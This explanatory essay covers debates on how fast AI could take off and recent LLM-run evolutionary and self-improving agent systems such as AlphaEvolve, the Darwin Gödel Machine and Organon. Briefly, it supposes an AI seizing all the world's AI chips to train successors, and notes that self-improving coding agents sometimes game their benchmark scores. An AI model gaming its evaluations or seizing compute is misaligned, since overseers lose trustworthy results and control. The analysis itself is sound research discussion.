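Byrnes asked what would happen if people sealed millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human text. Humans in a comparable situation invented language, mathematics, science and a global economy. He thinks the models would fail, because each new idea has to build on earlier ones. A language model can hold some new ideas in its context window, the text it is working with, but most of its knowledge is in its weights. To make lasting progress, it would have to keep changing those weights and be able to tell good ideas from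 bad ones. If it trained on its own conclusions without that ability, its mistakes would persist and lead to more mistakes.

A critic of this argument replied that humanity has progressed over millennia because each generation learns what it can and teaches the next, not because of continual learning within one lifetime. A million copies of one model could do the same by working for a week and passing their best results to the model's successor as training data. Byrnes considers this equivalent to letting a model retrain itself, with the same danger of accumulated errors. That danger is real, but the copies could run experiments, test programs and check proofs before passing anything on, so his argument is strongest in subjects where no reliable check exists.

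Some researchers are already working on the missing ability, continual learning. Byrnes published *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* in March 2026. A commenter replied by citing a method that Sakana AI had released a month earlier for quickly updating a language model's weights from a document. The commenter also argued that Byrnes defined continual learning too narrowly. The method does not refute Byrnes, because storing a document is much easier than building a new science, but it shows that developers can keep updating the weights after training.

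Byrnes and his critics also disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. In the interview, he cited a finding that models trained this way usually give answers the original model would have found within a thousand attempts. Making a one-in-a-thousand answer nearly certain takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. He estimated that pretraining contributes hundreds or thousands of bits, though he cautioned that outside researchers might not have the best methods. Ten bits can still matter a great deal in a long task. If a problem has ten stages and the original model has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each, it will solve the whole problem about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If reinforcement learning makes the model reliable at every stage, it will usually solve the problem.

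Later in 2026 he defended the same position in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. A commenter there agreed that language models get most of their basic concepts from pretraining but did not see what followed from this, because reinforcement learning then reshapes the models to varying degrees. Where most of the models' ability came from matters to a forecast that they will run out of human knowledge to imitate, but it does not show how much reinforcement learning can add in future.

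Byrnes has changed his mind on some points. In the interview he said he had never had a strong view of how far language models would go, but that, if forced to guess beforehand, "I suppose I would be surprised" by what they could now do. He had not yet installed a coding agent himself. He also withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau". In June 2026 he added a correction to an old post, noting that chess programs keep getting better at chess but are not going to take over the world. He now thinks language models may keep improving at many things but always be bad at certain others that matter.

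The new wording is more accurate but harder to test. Benchmark scores would have shown a plateau, but to test the revised claim, someone has to specify the missing abilities in advance. Byrnes began to do this in the interview. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, Anthropic's coding agent would be worse at using it than he was. He also doubted that a language model could learn to control an oddly shaped robot body with a month of practice and no reinforcement learning.

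### Looking for a bottleneck

Like Christiano, Greenblatt expects a weaker version of any powerful technology to come first. This is his main objection, and it does not depend on language models. He thinks someone with a much larger cluster will train a less efficient version that can automate a large part of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine early brain-like methods with language models and have the resulting systems learn from human text, which would make the methods useful sooner and spread the improvement over a longer period.

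Byrnes replies that anyone who predicts a slow takeoff must identify a bottleneck that would leave the AI capable enough to impress people but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he cannot think of one. He adds that researchers who understood the brain in outline could fill in missing details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. He also does not think imitation would help, because teaching someone to repeat whatever another person says might interfere with their efforts to understand that person.

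Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck may be efficiency. The first version might need 1,000 times more computation than a human lifetime involves, and researchers might take years to remove the excess. He notes that a short guide could explain how to build a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to work out what such a guide should contain.

Another commenter suggested that the bottleneck could be discovering all the parts of the brain's algorithm. Evolution works by small steps, so each part must have been useful when it appeared. There might be 20 important innovations, and AI with only some of them might be very expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled worker. Discovering the rest could take a long time. Byrnes answered that brain-like AI may well improve step by step, but that nobody will be impressed until it has nearly all the parts. A third commenter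 supported him, noting that engineers developed the steam engine from simpler machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing useful until the last piece is in place.

The steam engine analogy shows that the parts could come together suddenly, but it gives no reason to expect the last part to take the machine far beyond human level, because a copied engine with all its parts runs about as well as the original. To explain the rest of the rise in intelligence, Byrnes relies on improvements such as greater speed and more copies, which are plausible for software but need chips.

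Many researchers believe that language models have become vastly more efficient through thousands of small discoveries, which would suggest that a new kind of AI would also need years of refinement. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a longer reply cited in his July 2026 note, Byrnes argues that the main learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since the transformer replaced earlier designs in about 2018. He attributes most of the other gains to better training data and to fitting the software to particular chips.

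Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that the reduction might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and did not measure them separately.

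MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides better evidence for part of his account. The researchers tested many innovations individually and found that most produced small gains, less than tenfold in total. Most of the overall improvement came from a few changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Byrnes gives the example of a design ten times as efficient as its predecessor in a small model and 100 times as efficient in a large one. If developers adopt this design and then only build larger models, a common method of measurement will show continued algorithmic progress even though the algorithm has not changed.

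Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates how quickly the computation needed for a given level of capability falls. One analysis gives a 60-fold reduction a year and another gives 16-fold. The author expects about 20-fold over the next year, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold. These rates are compatible with slow improvement in the core algorithm if much of the gain comes from better data, including the output of stronger models.

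Byrnes's account supports a sharp takeoff only if brain-like AGI resembles the core algorithm rather than the whole process of building a language model. He thinks it will, because brain-like AGI would not depend on human text as language models do and its experiments would be cheap. He calls the history of language models weak evidence for either side, which is fair because he expects brain-like AGI to be a very different technology.

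### How much room there is above the brain

How fast and how far a takeoff could go also depends on how efficient the brain already is. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Cannell quotes, estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows at body temperature. Neurons use a lot of energy pumping ions back and forth so that they can fire again. Evolution has made some molecular machines almost perfectly efficient, but it had more than a billion years to refine them and far less time for general intelligence. Yudkowsky adds that a chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second, compared with about 100 for a neuron, so an expert designer should be able to get the same intelligence from fewer operations.

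Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that being far from a theoretical limit does not make a design bad. He assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules each. Improving this a millionfold would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules, enough to erase only about 33 bits at the physical minimum that Carlsmith used. Cannell thinks that is too little to reliably do what a synapse does. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory use less energy, but he expects them to be larger, slower or more easily disrupted by errors. He also notes that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it does one thing at a time, which is why AI runs on processors that do many things at once.

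He makes a similar argument about software. Evolution arrived at similar brain circuits in several distant lineages, and AI researchers have rediscovered the same general solution in neural networks. A design thousands of times better would have to be very different from all of these and very hard to find. Yudkowsky could answer that evolution has only built brains out of cells, so their similarity may reflect the limits of cells more than the limits of intelligence.

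Cannell then estimates how fast an AI could improve itself by training successors. He assumes that training a human-level system takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations and that each further level takes ten times as much. Writing soon after GPT-4's release, he thought the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. If human-level training takes 10²⁶ operations, an AI that took control of all these chips would not finish one further level in a week. If it takes 10²⁴, the AI would finish two levels and more than half of a third. The number of chips has grown greatly since then, so the same calculation would now give a faster rise, if one AI could take control of them.

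Yudkowsky is probably right that physics permits something much better than the brain, though Cannell is probably right that nobody could build it in a few days. But a machine could surpass the brain without being more efficient. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Even if its chips were 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, it could support the equivalent of 5,000 people, all thinking without rest and sharing what they learned. Cannell himself thinks that human-level minds running 100 or 1,000 times faster than ours may soon be possible.

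The disagreement over training is more serious for Byrnes. Cannell's range is 50 to 5,000 times higher than 2 × 10²² operations. One reason is that a chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second can fetch numbers from memory only about 10¹² times a second. If every synaptic operation needed a separate fetch, matching the speed of one brain would take about 100 such chips. Byrnes's estimate therefore requires an algorithm that can use each fetched number many times, as today's neural networks do. It is unknown whether the brain's algorithm permits this, and if it does not, a gaming card would be far too slow.

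### Observations that would count

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 data-centre chips will go from something unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI. He thinks a less extreme jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, is more likely. He gives it about a 10% chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance of happening at some point before extremely powerful superintelligence. He and Byrnes disagree less than the 3% figure suggests, because Byrnes predicts a broader event that could take up to two years.

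Greenblatt also thinks the huge investment in AI is modest evidence against a sudden takeoff, because people who expected a gradual takeoff predicted the investment and Yudkowsky did not. He considers the investment about twice as likely under the gradual view. By that estimate, someone who had given the two views equal odds would lower the sudden one to about 33%, and someone who had given it 90% would lower it to about 82%.

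The evidence against Byrnes would be more direct if a language model founded and ran a billion-dollar company by itself, or developed a new scientific field over many months without people choosing its ideas. Either achievement would show that the core he considers missing was unnecessary or that ordinary training had produced it. If brain-like systems became widely useful and then spent five or ten years improving before they surpassed people, his account of the brain could still be right, but his forecast of a sharp takeoff would be refuted.

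His view would gain support if language models kept getting better at familiar work but failed, year after year, at tests like his invented programming language. A small system would be stronger evidence if it learned such tasks from little experience, without a large store of human text, and improved rapidly when its designers added more chips. Today's small brain-inspired models do not provide this evidence, because they solve only narrow kinds of puzzle.

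The absence of such a system is only weak evidence against Byrnes, because he predicts that the crucial research will look unimpressive until about two years before superintelligence, or even until the final training run. An uneventful 2027 or 2028 would therefore fit his forecast almost as well as it would fit the gradual view. His predicted date is easier to check. If nobody has built brain-like AGI by 2050, he will have been wrong about the timing, though he could still maintain that the takeoff will be sudden.

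## Evolutionary search run by language models, 2022–2026

Byrnes doubts that a language model can keep building new ideas on its earlier ones. Since 2022, researchers have tried a limited version of this by putting language models inside evolutionary algorithms. The model writes the mutations and a program scores the results, so good ideas can accumulate in the population even if the model's weights never change. Some of these systems also rewrite their own code, which makes them the closest anyone has come to building Good's machine that designs a better machine. They also provide measurements on a question that Hanson and Yudkowsky had to debate without such data.

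### Edits that are likely to work

De Garis's machine flipped random bits, and AutoML-Zero altered random operations. Most changes of this kind do harm. Ordinary software breaks even more easily, since changing one character often stops a program from running. A language model trained on a huge amount of human-written code can propose an edit that leaves the program able to run and has some chance of improving it.

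Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea in 2022, in *Evolution through Large Models*. Their model had learned from changes that programmers saved on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It mutated short Python programs, each describing a simulated two-dimensional robot, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the best-moving robot of each shape. The system produced hundreds of thousands of working programs from a handful of starting ones, although the model's training data included no robots of this kind.

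In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied the method to open mathematical problems. One is to find the largest set of points, no three of them on a line, in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension, or 6,561 points in all. The largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a function that constructed one with 512. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this work as the first to show that language models could write functions that help discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem.

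FunSearch needed millions of proposals, each a single function of about 20 lines at most. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, needs only thousands and can edit hundreds of lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). By late 2026 some systems were getting good results from 100 proposals. The comparison is loose because the problems differ and each proposal from a newer model takes more computation, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

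FunSearch gained nothing from larger language models, whereas AlphaEvolve works better as its model improves. This matters for takeoff because a search that benefits from better models could in principle help build one, which would then improve the search.

These systems show that evolution becomes far more efficient when a language model that can already interpret programs chooses the mutations. The model learned which edits are promising through gradient descent on human writing, so these systems do not show that evolution could produce intelligence without a stock of human knowledge to start from.

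### How AlphaEvolve works

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a starting program with markers around the parts it may change, and a function that scores any solution. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose programs.** The database supplies one earlier program as the parent and several others as inspiration.
2. **Write the prompt.** AlphaEvolve combines those programs with their scores, its instructions and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
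3. **Propose an edit.** The language model replies with the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. **Score the result.** AlphaEvolve runs the new program on easy tests first and moves on to harder ones only if it does well.
5. **Store it.** The new program goes into the database with its score and may become a parent later.

Novikov and colleagues give the example of an edit to a program that trains an image classifier. The parent program's classifier labels 86.2% of the images correctly. The language model suggests replacing the network's three blocks of layers with six, so that it can learn more complex features, and penalising large weights, so that it copes better with new images. Random mutation might eventually make the same changes, but it would also try an enormous number of useless ones.

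AlphaEvolve's database uses ideas from two older methods to keep its programs varied, because keeping only the highest-scoring program would soon leave the search with many versions of one idea. One method divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately, and the other keeps the best program of each of several kinds. The first version of AlphaEvolve used two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.

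Because AlphaEvolve needs few candidates, it can use about 100 hours of computing to test each one. A thousand such tests take 100,000 computer-hours, which a large company can easily supply, but a million would take 100 million. FunSearch, which needed that many proposals, could work only on problems where a single processor could score a solution within about 20 minutes.

Language models have made the mutations in evolutionary search much better, but specifying a goal is still difficult. AlphaEvolve needs people to define success, typically by providing an evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the "fitness function". Writing one can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which describes how experts worked with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid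 solutions. By comparison, de Garis had allowed half an hour for each of his modules.

### New mathematics and a 1% saving

Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers, or matrices, in the usual way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. When programmers apply the new method repeatedly to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. It may not be faster in practice, because it multiplies complex numbers even when the original matrices contain only ordinary ones.

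AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by evolving a program that searched for such methods. The successful changes accumulated over 15 mutations. In all, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results for 14 matrix sizes.

Novikov and colleagues also tried more than 50 other mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For many of the problems, it evolved a series of search programs, each with a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. Early programs made large gains, and later ones were better at fine-tuning. The improvements on previous records were often small. For example, AlphaEvolve fitted 26 circles into a square with radii adding up to 2.6358, 0.07% more than the previous best of 2.6340. These are real discoveries, but all the problems had answers that a computer could score.

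Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule tasks, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also found more efficient circuits for Google's next AI chips and sped up an important piece of code in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, speeding up Gemini's training is literally recursive self-improvement.

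However, the loop is very weak. The 23% speed-up saved only 1% of total training time, so that piece of code must have taken up about 5% of the total, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. If every new generation of Gemini produced another saving of 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve training time. By comparison, AI developers gain 1% in efficiency about every three days at the threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress that Crox used to correct Cotra's forecast.

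Shortening a training run does not make the model better at proposing edits. To get a better model, Google would have to use the saved time for more training, and a run 1% larger would produce a model that was barely better. Stronger models may since have found larger savings, but the published figures are evidence of useful engineering, not of the start of an intelligence explosion.

AlphaEvolve gave Google an exclusive advantage only briefly. The company now sells access to it, as Google's Tamulevičius announced. Five months after AlphaEvolve appeared, *CodeEvolve* (2025) presented an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Hanson had expected methods to spread this way.

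### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, but it does not rewrite itself. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, was one of the paper's senior authors.

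The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the software that gives it instructions, lets it use tools and controls its next step. The agent edits this software, while the language model stays the same. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files.

In each round, the machine chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance of being chosen. The machine uses the parent's test records to propose a new feature, and the parent then adds that feature to a copy of its own code. If the copy can still edit code, it goes into the archive with its score. Keeping weaker agents matters because a change that does not help at once may allow a later improvement, as with the walkers in POET.

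Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A run on this benchmark took about two weeks and cost a lot in language model fees. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. So part of the apparent gain came from choosing the agent that happened to do best on a small sample.

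The new features were sensible but not very original. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, to replace a specific piece of text, and to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. On SWE-bench, the final agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but it was still behind the best closed systems.

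Zhang and colleagues also compared the machine with two restricted versions, both of which did worse. In one, the original agent made every modification, so better agents could not use their skills to produce better successors. This version's scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other had no archive, and each agent had to build on the latest one, so a bad change held back everything that followed.

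The first comparison is good evidence of feedback, since improved agents evidently made better improvements. But it does not show that the feedback was growing stronger. In Bostrom's terms, whether it grows stronger depends on how fast recalcitrance rises.

### Scores and descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, which is plausible because self-improvement is itself a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* challenges this assumption, finding that an agent's present score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

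Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks and agent B solves 40%. A's three offspring solve 40%, 42% and 44%, while B's solve 52%, 55% and 58%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to favour A because A itself scored higher. The Huxley-Gödel Machine combines the results of each agent's descendants, which gives 42% for A and 55% for B, so it would search B's branch more. Its name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants.

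One possible reason for the mismatch is that some changes raise an agent's score without helping its descendants improve. An agent might score higher by attempting every task five times, while another might reorganise its code with no immediate benefit but make later changes easier. The best agent in Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench run had ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents, so a search that built only on the highest-scoring agent would have missed it.

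This method would be equivalent to Schmidhuber's ideal machine if researchers had perfect knowledge of every agent's descendants, but they can only estimate an agent's potential by creating and testing some of its offspring. The Huxley-Gödel Machine still produced better agents than earlier methods in less time. Its best agent beat SWE-agent, a leading open-source agent designed by people, when both used the same language model.

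This finding weakens any inference from benchmark scores to takeoff, because scores can keep rising while the ability to produce further improvements stays the same or falls. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, likewise notes that a system can keep producing better agents without improving the procedure that produces them.

### Systems that edit their own search

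The obvious next step is to let a system change that procedure. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes two successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Mendel Gödel Machine compares how agents from different branches handled the same task and uses the differences to guide its changes. Hyperagents lets the system modify both the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes improvements.

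Yu and colleagues use a similar pair of agents to design optimisation programs. One agent edits the program, and the other rewrites both agents' instructions. In 100 steps, starting from a very simple program, the pair produced versions that beat the best human-designed ones in three areas of optimisation.

Organon, which researchers at Huawei presented in October 2026, can change more of itself. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single agent that runs an evolutionary search and stops at intervals to examine the results. It may then rewrite how it chooses parents, produces variations, keeps candidates, remembers results or diagnoses problems, and it can undo a change that does not work. The population and its history survive each revision.

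On one programming-contest task, the agent found that major redesigns succeeded only when they started from programs under about 27 kilobytes. Its selection rule had been discarding these short programs because longer ones scored higher, so it changed the rule to keep the best short one. On another task, the agent found that one of its rules was reversed and had been keeping the five weakest candidates. After correcting the rule, it restored a discarded program, from which the eventual winner descended.

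Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three other evolutionary systems on 21 tasks. All four systems used the same language model and could generate at most 100 candidates per task.

| Tasks | Organon's result |
|---|---|
| Ten programming-contest problems | Best on all ten, with an average score 20.5% above the next system, EvoX |
| Speeding up four pieces of code for AI chips | Best on three; on the fourth, a 2.29-fold speed-up against EvoX's 2.75-fold |
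| Three mathematical constructions | Best on one, last or third on the other two |
| Four computer-systems problems | Best on three, two of them by tiny margins, and a four-way tie on the other |

The contest results are impressive because Ahmed and colleagues measured the final scores on test cases not used in the search. But they did not run Organon without its ability to revise itself, so the source of its advantage is uncertain. They report that on 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. This is weak evidence that revision caused the improvement, because the first revision typically came after only four of the 100 attempts, and most of the improvement would probably have come after that point anyway.

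None of these systems changes its underlying language model, but *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes one that does. Its model proposes edits to machine-learning programs during an evolutionary search. The researchers recorded edits and programs that worked, trained the model to produce more like them, and put it back into the search. On a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions, its medal rate rose from 39.4% to 60.6% with the same search procedure and the same 12 hours per task. An enhanced search raised the rate to 71.2%, ahead of GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

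This is closer to the feedback that a takeoff would require, but it covers only one round. To find out whether the gains compound, researchers would have to train a second model on the trained model's searches, train a third on the second model's searches, and compare the gains.

| System | What it can change | What people keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for the user's problem and some of its own prompts | Language models, scoring and search procedure |
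| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its agents' code | Language model, benchmark and rule for choosing parents |
| Yu and colleagues' agents | An optimisation program and both agents' instructions | Language model, scoring and rule for choosing parents |
| Organon | Its search procedure, tools, memory and instructions | Available language models, official scoring and number of candidates |
| Frontis-MA1 | Solutions and, through training, the model's weights | Training tasks, scoring and training method |

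Every system in the table depends on people to decide what counts as better. Researchers keep the official score out of the machine's reach. This avoids de Garis's problem of a machine that changes its own standards, but limits these systems to goals people already know how to score.

### Whether the gains compound

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) reran the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines with newer language models. They also tested their own method, ELITE, which does not use task scores to guide the search. In each generation, ELITE makes seven different changes to copies of the same agent, has the language model inspect the resulting code, and combines the changes that seem to fit together. It checks only that the new agent runs properly.

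The Darwin and Huxley machines evolved on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to the original benchmark. Ren and colleagues then tested the final agents on those tasks and on two benchmarks not used during evolution. The results with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time and cost of a run |
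|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | None |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours, $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours, $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours, $8 |

The two machines that used scores gained over 26 points on the tasks they practised on and almost nothing elsewhere. The agents could have gamed their scores, as such agents sometimes do, but ordinary overfitting could produce the same pattern, since a change that helps with 60 particular tasks may be useless for others. With a second language model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. The Darwin and Huxley machines each gained six points on SWE-bench Verified, but only the Huxley machine improved on Polyglot, by eight points.

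In the original Darwin experiments, the improvements had transferred much better. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. A likely reason is that the starting agent lacked basic tools that help with almost any programming task. Once a model can work well without those tools, fewer general improvements remain, and the search is more likely to find tricks that suit one benchmark.

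The two experiments also show that replacing the language model, which evolution left unchanged, helped more than two weeks of self-improvement. Ren and colleagues started from the same simple agent software as Zhang and colleagues. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that software solved 20% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks at first and 50% after 80 rounds of evolution. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it solved 64% before any evolution, although on a different selection of tasks.

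In one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first successful update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four later updates added only 5.0 points in total, and the score fell twice along the way. This resembles Yudkowsky's self-improving compiler. When they started with a well-established agent and the stronger model Claude Opus 5.5, the score rose more steadily, from 71.7% to 73.3% after one successful update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. However, the whole gain amounts to seven more tasks out of 60.

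An agent that solves 86.7% of the benchmark's 60 tasks has only eight left, so its score would have to level off even if its abilities were growing faster than ever. A better test would be to have the starting agent and the final agent improve the same unfamiliar program, with the same budget, and compare the results.

*Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. Its system evolves solutions to geometric problems together with "optimizers", sets of instructions for improving those solutions. The optimizers compete to improve the same solutions, receive ratings like those of chess players, and rewrite one another. With equal computing budgets, the full system reached a higher best score than a standard evolutionary program on all three problems.

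The researchers then took the best optimizer, stopped it from changing, and put it into the standard program. It often did better than the original instructions on two of the problems but worse on the third, and it never matched the full system. So the system had learned something reusable about how to improve solutions, but much of its advantage came from continually adapting to the current problem. Improvements will compound much less if an optimizer has to adapt afresh to each problem than if its skills transfer to new ones.

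Organon also starts afresh on every task, though Ahmed and colleagues want future versions to carry what they learn from one task to the next. The evidence for compounding improvement will be limited to short runs on narrow problems until a system does this over many tasks, with each improvement making the next one faster.

### What evolution itself adds

A strong language model can also work without a population of candidates, so the evolutionary part may explain only some of these results. *Frontis-MA1* suggests that evolutionary search does help. With each of four leading language models, its evolutionary search did better on machine-learning competitions than two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running the same model. On a separate benchmark of scientific problems, a model matched the best known result on 50% of tasks with the evolutionary search, up from 20% without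 it.

Ren and colleagues' results are less favourable. One version of their system made a single change in each generation and kept it if the program still ran. Without a population or selection by score, it improved from 60.0% to 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro. That was five points, or three of 60 tasks, below the Darwin Gödel Machine, which needed 810 test runs to reach its score. The result comes from one run, but it suggests that most of the gain came from the language model's ability to find faults in the agent's code.

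The difference may depend on how easily the model can predict the effect of a change. A programmer can tell without an experiment that an agent needs a better way to edit files. It is much harder to predict which of several neural networks will learn best from a given dataset, or which packing program will find a slightly better arrangement. Trying many candidates and keeping the best ones helps more when the effects are hard to predict.

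Combining candidates can help too. Suppose a solution needs two independent ideas, each of which appears in one attempt out of 100. Both will appear together in only one attempt out of 10,000, but a search that can recognise each idea and combine them will have both after about 150 attempts on average. This works only if the score rewards partial success, because otherwise the search will discard an attempt that contains one good idea.

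In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a method that recombines parts of different attempts and divides the problem into smaller goals, which let it score unfinished attempts. With the same amount of computation, it did better on mathematics and programming problems than both a majority vote among repeated answers and a standard tree search, which only extends existing attempts. Some of this advantage comes from the smaller goals rather than from recombination.

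The main alternative to an evolutionary algorithm is a team of agents that share notes and decide for themselves what to try. Ahmed and colleagues argue that such teams tend to follow whichever approach is currently ahead. They say that shared experience can lead the agents in CORAL to agree too early, and that the coordinating agent in SwarmResearch gives nearly all its effort to the leading branch. An evolutionary algorithm can counter this with a simple rule that preserves variety. However, Ahmed and colleagues were explaining why their own system was needed, and their experiments included neither CORAL nor SwarmResearch.

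Alpöge guided Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous mathematical result of 2026. The published accounts do not describe a population of scored candidates, so the proof does not appear to have come from a system like AlphaEvolve. Evolution would have been hard to apply, because a checker can confirm that a proof is complete but has no natural way to score an unfinished one. AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems allowed small improvements to be scored, as when a slightly better packing of circles gets a slightly higher score.
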